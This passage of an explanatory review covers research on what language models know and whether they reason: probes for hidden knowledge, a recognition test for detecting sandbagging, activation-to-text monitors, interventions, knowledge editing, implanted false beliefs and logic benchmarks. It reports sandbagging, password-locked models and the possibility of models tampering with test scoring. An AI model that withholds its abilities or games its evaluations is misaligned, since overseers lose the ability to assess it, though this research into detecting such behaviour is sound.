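### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold more facts than they state. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had a single short answer, such as a book's author or a vehicle's manufacturer. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, had a language model mark them as right or wrong, and added the right answer if it was missing.

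Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge with K, the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher score. Scores can be external, such as the probability that the model produces the answer, or that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also be internal, from a linear probe of the model's activations. The researchers trained their probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. When the probe gives a clearly higher K than any external score, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

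One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight right-wrong pairs. When the answers were ranked by the model's probability of producing them, "BMW" came first with 0.761. The right answer ranked above the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs, so K was 0.375. Asking the model to verify each answer raised K to 0.625. The probe ranked both right answers above all four wrong ones, for a K of 1.

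The probe gave the highest K for all three models and all four question types. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best outside score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Choosing whichever of the 1,000 answers the probe scored highest raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

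The comparison favours the probe in one way, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same four types of question and the outside scores were not. In the Volvo case, it could have learned from other vehicles that the right manufacturer's name often repeats a word from the question. That shortcut would rarely help with authors or record labels, where the gap also appeared, but better questioning might still close part of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues tested three outside scores, but their definition requires the probe to beat every possible one.

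If even some of these cases are genuine, a model can output a falsehood while its activations rank the right answer first. The fault would then lie between the representation and the output, and a better representation of truth would not be enough to fix it.

### A recognition test for withheld answers

Some models give wrong answers to questions they answer correctly under other instructions. Researchers call this sandbagging when it makes a model look less capable than it is. To detect it, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method called the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. The adapted test gives the model a multiple-choice question and compares the model's activations at the last token of each option.

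The method starts from questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to do otherwise. If x is the list of activations for an option, the recognition direction is

w = average over known questions of (x for the right option − average x for the wrong options).

For a new question, each option j gets the score

r_j = x_j · w,

and the test takes the option with the highest score as the one the model recognises.

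In this invented example, each activation has two numbers, and the answers to two questions are known. For the first question, the right option's activation is (3, 1) and the wrong options average (1, 1), a difference of (2, 0). For the second, the right option's activation is (2, 3) and the wrong options average (0, 1), a difference of (2, 2). The average of the two differences is w = (2, 1). The new question asks for the capital of Andorra.

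| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Andorra la Vella | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Barcelona | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Toulouse | (0, 2) | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Zaragoza | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The test picks Andorra la Vella. If the model outputs "Barcelona", the top score is 5 − 3 = 2 higher than the output's score. Dingeto treats a large gap between these two scores as a sign that the model is withholding an answer. The w used for this warning score has to come from a version of the model from before any training that might have taught it to withhold answers.

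Dingeto instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test identified the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87 when the models knew the answer and 0.28 to 0.40 when they did not. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

Having more than two options matters because, with only two, a probe can detect which option the model is about to output and pick the other one. A two-option probe scored 0.985 this way, but its score fell to chance when Dingeto fitted it on honest answers and tested it on false ones. The recognition test passed the same check.

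The test also helps to separate withheld answers from erased ones. Dingeto counts an answer as withheld if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it back, and as erased if these fail. The test still reached 0.93 on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to show its ability only after a password. Unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, cut accuracy on the same base model from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never been able to answer.

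The separation was less clean in other cases. Unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered accuracy on biology, from 0.91 to 0.68, and one unlearning method left another model at 0.51. Erased knowledge may not be gone permanently, because brief retraining can restore some of it. A low score could mean that a fact was erased or that the model never held it. The test is not valid for models trained to defeat it.

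Reading a model's activations did not always add much. The password-locked model gave its wrong answers with low confidence, so its outputs alone gave reason for suspicion. On the same 0-to-1 scale that Poulis and colleagues used, the score for separating withheld answers from unknown ones was 0.85 with outputs alone, 0.89 with activations alone, and 0.93 with both. Dingeto found that activations help most when a model gives its wrong answers confidently.

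### Translating activations into text

With a probe or a recognition test, the researcher has to supply the statement or the candidate answers. Other tools produce words directly from the activations, so they can reveal things the researcher didn't think to ask about.

The Jacobian lens lists words for the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly, and the lens averages these tables over many word positions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

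Natural language autoencoders produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards them for making the reconstruction r as close as possible to the original activation h. The quality measure is

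1 − (average of ‖h − r‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²),

where m is the average activation and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. Guessing the average every time would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that, in practice, the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

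Some descriptions have led to findings that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before any Russian appeared in the output, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated answer.

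However, the descriptions made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Claims were more often right when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words. The description of one text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, though the text did not mention them.

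Errors like this are a particular problem for tests of knowledge, because the copy that writes the description is a language model with its own stored facts. If it describes an activation for "Andorra" as being about a small country in the Pyrenees, the location may have come from the activation or from the copy.

Researchers can check a description's claims about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes, such as that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made test scenarios more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned testing less often. This result supports using the tool to spot trends, but it can't confirm any single description.

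*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the view of Anthropic's interpretability team as of December 2026. The team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already uses activation-to-text tools in the monitors it runs on its products, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

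### What a probe can find and what the model can use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that the probe can extract, but the model itself may be unable to extract it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could output everyone's birth month but could not determine whether the month was even-numbered without writing it out first. A probe trained on activations that encode the month could easily learn to separate even months from odd ones, since there are only twelve to memorise, and would then detect a property that the model cannot use. A control task would reveal this problem, because random labels for the twelve months would be just as easy to learn.

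A control task cannot show whether information encoded in a model affects its output. A probe can therefore easily read a state that still fails Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Poulis and colleagues used a linear probe on only the last token, so they would have missed facts that a model stores in a more complicated pattern or spreads across several tokens.

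Changing a model's activations gives direct evidence of whether the model uses the information in them. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

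## Changing activations and weights to see whether knowledge is used

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so testing Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the activations or weights that carry a fact, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and observes how the output changes. The intervention affects a single run if made to activations and every later run if made to weights.

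### Patching: copying an activation into another run

Patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe a version called causal tracing, using the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter first runs the prompt normally and saves all the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter then adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and runs the prompt again, and the probability falls to 0.001. In a third run, also with noise, the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and word position with the saved one and lets the remaining layers finish. The effect of that activation is

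effect = p(Seattle, noisy run with the activation restored) − p(Seattle, noisy run).

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.6, for example, the effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of what the noise had removed. Experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. Researchers also use patching to look for the unstated middle step when a question requires two stored facts.

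A large effect shows that the restored activations carry enough information to bring the answer back when the rest of the run is damaged, but the model may not depend on them in an undamaged run, where the same information may reach the output by another route.

### Steering: adding a direction

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. Dingeto used w, the recognition direction from the test for withheld answers. If x is the activation at a wrong option, the new activation is

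x + αw,

where α sets the strength of the push. The 18.9% success rate on Gemma 2 9B, against 0.5% for random directions, has a confidence interval from about 13% to 27%. The effect grew with α, and steering also worked on another model, phi-4, at 12.2%.

Steering the model towards a wrong option might work just by making it more likely to output that option's letter. To test this, Dingeto added the direction for that letter at the same tokens, and the model never switched to the steered option. The recognition direction seems to act earlier, while the model is still comparing the options.

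An effect of this size is good evidence that the direction can influence the answer, since random pushes almost never did. It does not mean that recognition accounts for 19% of the model's decision. The push failed in about four cases out of five, and the figure depends on α and on how strongly the model favoured the right answer to begin with. Steering can also produce activations that do not occur in normal use. Makelov and colleagues have shown that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway, which would make a direction look more important than it is.

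Steering also does not show whether the direction is necessary. Dingeto tried to test this by deleting the direction, but did not establish that it was.

### Ablation: deleting a direction

Ablation removes whatever part of an activation lies along a given direction. If h is the activation and u is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along u = (1, 0) gives (0, 4). Researchers often delete a probe's direction in this way and measure how much worse the model does at its task. They take a large drop in performance to mean that the model needed the information, and no drop to mean that it did not.

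*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually remains in the activation after the deletion. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, both 1 when a statement is true and both 0 when it is false, and the probe uses the first. Deleting the first number disables that probe, but a new probe can read the second perfectly. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first number and stays the same if they use the second. The information was available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

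Jiang tested this on small models trained on tasks with a known correct state at every step. These included parity, which is tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. For one model on the parity task, the probe's accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after. For another model, on the bracket task, the deletion reduced the model's task accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe still scored 100%.

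A stronger test repeats the procedure. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then deletes all of these directions in the running model and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Jiang measures damage as

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

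A fall from 100% to 60% on parity, where chance is 50%, is a loss of 0.8 of the above-chance accuracy. On parity and a task about reordering objects, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed between 0.78 and 0.98 of the above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random directions removed less than 0.04. Most of the models' performance therefore depended on information that had looked unused. Larger pretrained models also lost most of their accuracy on parity, although the deletion in those models was usually incomplete.

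In one parity run, deleting 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, about chance, but the model still solved the task. The model may not have needed the information at that layer, or the information may have survived in a form that linear probes cannot detect. Ablation and patching can also give conflicting results. In one pretrained model tested on parity, restoring a late layer's activation recovered about 97% of what a corrupted input had removed, but deleting any single direction at that layer did not hurt performance.

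Jiang's tasks involve tracking a changing state rather than recalling stored facts, so the numbers may be different for a fact about Andorra. The same check still applies, and it requires only one more probe. If a new probe can still read the fact after the deletion, the experiment has not tested whether the model needs the fact.

### Editing a stored fact

Editing methods change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. ROME, one of the best known, treats part of a layer as a lookup table in which a pattern for a subject retrieves a pattern for what the model associates with it. To change the city associated with the Space Needle, for example, ROME makes a small change to that layer's weights so that the pattern for the Space Needle retrieves a different city.

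In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that knowing where causal tracing locates a fact barely helps predict how well an edit at a given layer will work. They tested edits on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in these scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored 99% on average at its default layer and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

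A successful edit therefore does not confirm where the model stored the original fact. The edit may simply override it from somewhere else.

### Ripple effects

An edit may also change one answer and nothing else. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the other facts that ought to change with an edit its ripple effects. They wrote six kinds of test for what should change and what should stay the same. Suppose an experimenter edits a model so that Andorra borders Portugal as well as France and Spain. The six tests would then look like this:

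| Test | Question | Correct answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Does Portugal border Andorra? | Yes |
| Facts about the new object | Is Portuguese an official language in any country bordering Andorra? | Yes |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Does the country containing the Grandvalira ski resort border Portugal? | Yes |
| Other names for the subject | Does the Principality of Andorra border Portugal? | Yes |
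| Preservation | Does Andorra still border France? | Yes |
| Unrelated facts about the subject | What is Andorra's capital? | Andorra la Vella |

A real test would also include questions whose correct answer is "no".

Cohen and colleagues built a set of 5,000 edits and tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but often failed to change other facts that followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better than any of the three methods.

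Later methods still have this problem. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, using the popular subjects from Cohen's set. The edits themselves succeeded 95–99% of the time, but on average only 63% of the facts that should have changed did so, and 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

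Their own method scored 72.1% for logical generalisation on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier method. But their method works out some of the related facts in advance and edits those too, so the higher score is weak evidence that the model draws the consequences itself.

Failing a ripple test does not prove that an edit was superficial. Because of the reversal curse, a model might fail "Does Portugal border Andorra?" even if it had learned the new border from ordinary text. A fair test would compare edited facts with facts that the model learned from ordinary text.

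Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, come closer to that comparison. They tried three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F. They used a persuasive prompt, a weight-editing method called AlphaEdit, and training on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the fact. They then set tasks where the fact mattered but was not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

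AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompt worked on the indirect tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged, which qualifies Cohen's good result for prompting. After training on documents, the model usually used the implanted facts in the indirect tasks and kept defending them when another model argued against them. Ordinary truth probes also classed most of these facts as true.

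The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probe caught most of the falsehoods and missed mainly the most plausible ones. The researchers caution that it may have detected quirks of the invented documents rather than disbelief.

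The damage that edits do to neighbouring facts fits Mácha's thesis, but the document training shows that a model can use a fact widely without having a separate entry for it. The training result is more important for the critics' complaint about knowledge, although training changes too many weights to show where the fact is.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Interventions can also test a whole explanation of how a model reaches its answers. Suppose the explanation is that the model first determines whether something is a country and then applies the rule that countries have borders. A researcher picks the part of the network that supposedly holds "is a country" and copies that part's state from a run about a violin into the run about Andorra. If the explanation is right, the output should change from "yes" to "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps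 in which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. In causal abstraction, the underlying theory, a simple algorithm explains a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects.

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

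The network was small enough to search exhaustively. The search found 85 sub-networks that each computed XOR perfectly alone, with an average of about 536 consistent readings of what their parts did. Two candidate algorithms also passed tests with interchange interventions perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to parts of the network.

In statistical terms, the explanation is not identifiable, because the evidence also fits other explanations. Networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer explanations, so a language model might be less ambiguous than a toy network, but nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check.

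The problem gets worse if researchers can match the algorithm to the network however they like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, some matching makes any algorithm fit any network that solves the task. They then trained flexible, nonlinear matchings on language models given sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The matchings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples even for models with random weights, so the score must have come from the matching itself. Linear matchings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, so they give a more meaningful test, but only if the model stores the relevant information linearly.

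Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) looked for a better score in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They used ten systems whose correct explanations are known, including electronic circuits and a simulated gas. In six further experiments, they planted a specific error in an explanation. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two of the six errors, while their new score detected all six. This is partly because calculating the new score also involves disturbing the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

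Rare errors take many interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong in a proportion p of cases, the chance of catching it at least once in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

It takes about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching an error that appears in 1% of cases. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that a contrived enough matching could still pass their new test.

Other researchers have tried to find the algorithm without proposing one first. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that this is possible under additional assumptions, although the recovered intermediate quantities may be expressed in a slightly different form. In a small network trained to test divisibility, one expected concept closely matched a recovered quantity, but others matched less well. A poor match is hard to interpret, because the network may be solving the problem in some other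 way.

An auditor who wants only to predict or control the model does not need a unique explanation, only one that works reliably. But to learn whether the model inferred that Andorra has borders or recalled it, the auditor needs a test that would give different results in the two cases. An explanation may also hold for some inputs and not others, and a single average score would not show this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses interchange interventions to separate the inputs an explanation accounts for well from those it does not. An auditor could use this method to check which group the question about Andorra falls into before relying on the explanation.

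## Testing logical inference on newly generated problems

Interventions can help show whether a model inferred that Andorra has borders or recalled it, but they require white-box access. With black-box access, a tester can write a problem whose answer the model cannot have stored and check whether the model solves it. A correct answer is evidence of inference only if the test rules out other ways of reaching it.

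A model may answer a problem correctly without logical inference by recalling the answer from its training data. The wording may also give the answer away, for instance if the longest option is usually right. A model that can run programs or search the web may also exploit the test by finding the answer key or tampering with the scoring. Generating new problems deals with recall of the answer, but revealing wording and exploitation of the test need separate precautions.

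### Generating problems from a logic

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a program that generates logic problems together with their proofs. Every proof repeats the rule from the Andorra example: all A are B, x is an A, so x is B.

The program creates a chain of 3 to 10 categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives them properties such as "small" or "not hot". It places an individual in one category and moves up the chain for a chosen number of steps, called hops. It then turns the chain into English sentences and asks whether the individual has a certain property. The answer is "true" about half the time, so a model that always outputs "true" scores about 50%. The categories have invented names such as "wumpus", so that real-world knowledge cannot help.

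One five-hop problem contains 18 statements, including that Alex is a zumpus, and the task is to decide whether "Alex is hot" is true or false. Six of the statements are needed. Zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, and impuses are dumpuses, so Alex is a dumpus. No dumpus is hot, so the answer is "false". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus" but then continued up the chain of categories instead of applying the rule that no dumpus is hot. It then used a made-up rule that numpuses are jompuses, and finally answered "true".

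The problem also contains a distractor, "Every yumpus is hot". Without it, only one sentence would mention heat, and a model could copy the answer from that sentence without working out what Alex is. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT got almost every answer right when the problems had no distractors. This distractor still leaves a cue, because yumpuses appear nowhere else in the problem, and a model could learn to ignore any category mentioned only once. Giving the yumpuses a chain of their own would remove this cue.

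Saparov and He varied the number of hops and the order of the sentences, with 400 problems for each combination of settings. InstructGPT did well on one and three hops. On five hops, its accuracy fell to chance when the sentences came in the reverse order of the proof. It did much better when the categories were real and the statements true. Five hops were then no harder than three, probably because the model could skip steps by recalling facts.

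They also checked each written step against the rules. In the five-hop problems with invented words, 93% of the steps were valid. Most of the failed proofs first went wrong with a step that was valid but unhelpful, as in Alex's case. InstructGPT could usually apply the rule but had trouble choosing where to apply it, which the final answers alone would not have shown.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

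People tend to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this a content effect. To look for it in a model, a tester compares arguments like these:

| Argument | Valid? | Believable conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| All mammals are warm-blooded. Whales are mammals. So whales are warm-blooded. | Yes | Yes |
| All mammals lay eggs. Whales are mammals. So whales lay eggs. | Yes | No |
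| All mammals are warm-blooded. Whales are warm-blooded. So whales are mammals. | No | Yes |
| All mammals are warm-blooded. Pigeons are warm-blooded. So pigeons are mammals. | No | No |

Validity and belief agree in the first and last rows and conflict in the middle two. The size of the effect is

content effect = accuracy when they agree − accuracy when they conflict.

A model that gets 95% right when an argument's validity and its conclusion's believability agree, and 80% when they conflict, has a content effect of 15 points. A model that judged only whether the conclusion was believable would score 100% and 0%. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so the tester has to report the two scores separately.

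A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise. The instructions should therefore tell the model to assume the premises are true, or it may label the argument about egg-laying whales invalid because its first sentence is false. The test should also contain as many invalid arguments as valid ones. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses 240 valid and 240 invalid arguments for reasoning about what people ought to do, and the same numbers for reasoning about what is known.

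Content effects are common in language models. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which models given a choice of conclusions favoured the plausible ones regardless of logic. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found this bias to be significant in most of the models it tested. The bias shows that a model's reasoning depends partly on subject matter, which should not affect logical inference. It doesn't rule out that the model draws inferences, since people have the same bias.

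### The argument from training

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that these biases arise because training on text rewards local coherence rather than logical entailment. Next-word prediction doesn't check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Valid conclusions in ordinary text are usually also familiar, so a model can predict well by learning which statements tend to occur together. Problems unlike the training text would distinguish this from logical inference, and models should fail on them if the argument is correct.

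The paper also proves that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. One of its proofs uses questions that no computer program can always answer correctly, so that proof isn't specific to language models and also applies to Cyc.

Herrmann and Levinstein's point about goals and means partly answers the argument from training, since applying a general rule may be the best way to predict text that follows one. Developers now also reward reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, for correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Training therefore no longer rewards only the production of likely text, although a model can still reach a correct answer through invalid steps.

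*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in a model's earlier answers lead it to make more. The researchers gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and had the model keep a running total. They also planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. Models that answered immediately made more mistakes as the number of planted errors rose, as the critics would expect of a system that continues whatever pattern it is given. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps partly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

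GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, was an early test of the critics' prediction. They turned school-level word problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed, and fell much further when the problem included an irrelevant remark. Neither change affects the reasoning needed, so the results suggested that models were partly matching familiar problems. However, new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and a pupil might also assume that every remark in an exam question matters. The study also tested the models available in 2024, and the dispute has since moved to reasoning models.

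### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

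Accuracy fell to about zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they could have written much more. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference.

The critics' strongest evidence came from comparing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. If that is the reason, success depended on how familiar the puzzle was rather than how much reasoning it required.

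One objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, a ten-disk solution needs 10,230 tokens, well below the study's limit of 64,000, and only puzzles with 13 or more disks would exceed the limit. If a model rewrote its whole list of moves after every move, however, seven disks would need about 80,000 tokens.

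Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255. They also dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. A lack of output space therefore cannot explain the whole collapse.

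The objection to River Crossing was more successful. The original study had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs. On solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a boat for two, the version that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four. That solution takes 197 trips but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

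### How small errors add up

A model can also fail a long puzzle because it occasionally makes a mistake in applying a rule it has. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

pⁿ.

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same arithmetic limits Cyc's longer arguments. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy appears to collapse suddenly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

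| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% |

This also weakens a more recent version of the critics' case. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy again fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. They argue that the accuracy of a model running a genuine algorithm should decline gradually, so an abrupt fall is a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the formula above and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so an abrupt fall cannot show which of the two a model is doing.

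The simple formula is only a rough guide. Sinha and colleagues found that errors became more frequent as the task went on, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that assuming independent errors fitted their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up until they tip the model into a wrong output. For a task of length c with two main ways to go wrong, their formula for accuracy reduces to

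1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r is the rate of noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The full formula fitted most of their results, from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts, but failed completely in one case. It too produces a steep fall without any rule being missing.

Better evidence that a model has the rule comes from testing single steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into its 1,048,575 moves and used separate calls to a language model for each one. The system repeated the calls for a move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

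pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead results in about one wrong move in a million, and a four-vote lead in about one in 100 million. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using a relatively small, non-reasoning model. This shows that such a model can carry out individual moves reliably. It is weaker evidence of planning ability, because the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance.

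Reasoning models have also become better at long tasks without this help. In the running-total task, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, which would mean about one error in 10,000 steps if its errors were independent. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 432 numbers. The models were given the plan in this task, so it too measured execution rather than the ability to find a solution.

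Accumulated errors don't explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves. Its accuracy per move must have varied with the puzzle, so the critics can still argue that it applied rules less reliably in unfamiliar settings.

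### Contamination

A model may also score highly without inference if its training data contained the test problems or close variants, which is known as contamination. One check is to compare scores on an older test with scores on a newer one of similar difficulty. Shojaee and colleagues did this with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 exams, but models did worse, which suggests that the models may have trained on the older problems.

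The comparison is only suggestive, because people and models may find different problems easier. Generating new problems after training avoids this difficulty. So does using unsolved problems, which have no answer to recall. AI systems have now proved several major open conjectures, some with computer-checked proofs. But a model can still recall a method. The starting position of a newly generated Tower of Hanoi puzzle may appear nowhere on the web, but many textbooks contain the algorithm for solving it. PrOntoQA avoids known facts, but its rule is equally familiar. These tests can show that a model applies a general rule to new premises, but not that it discovered the rule.

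### Cheating on the test
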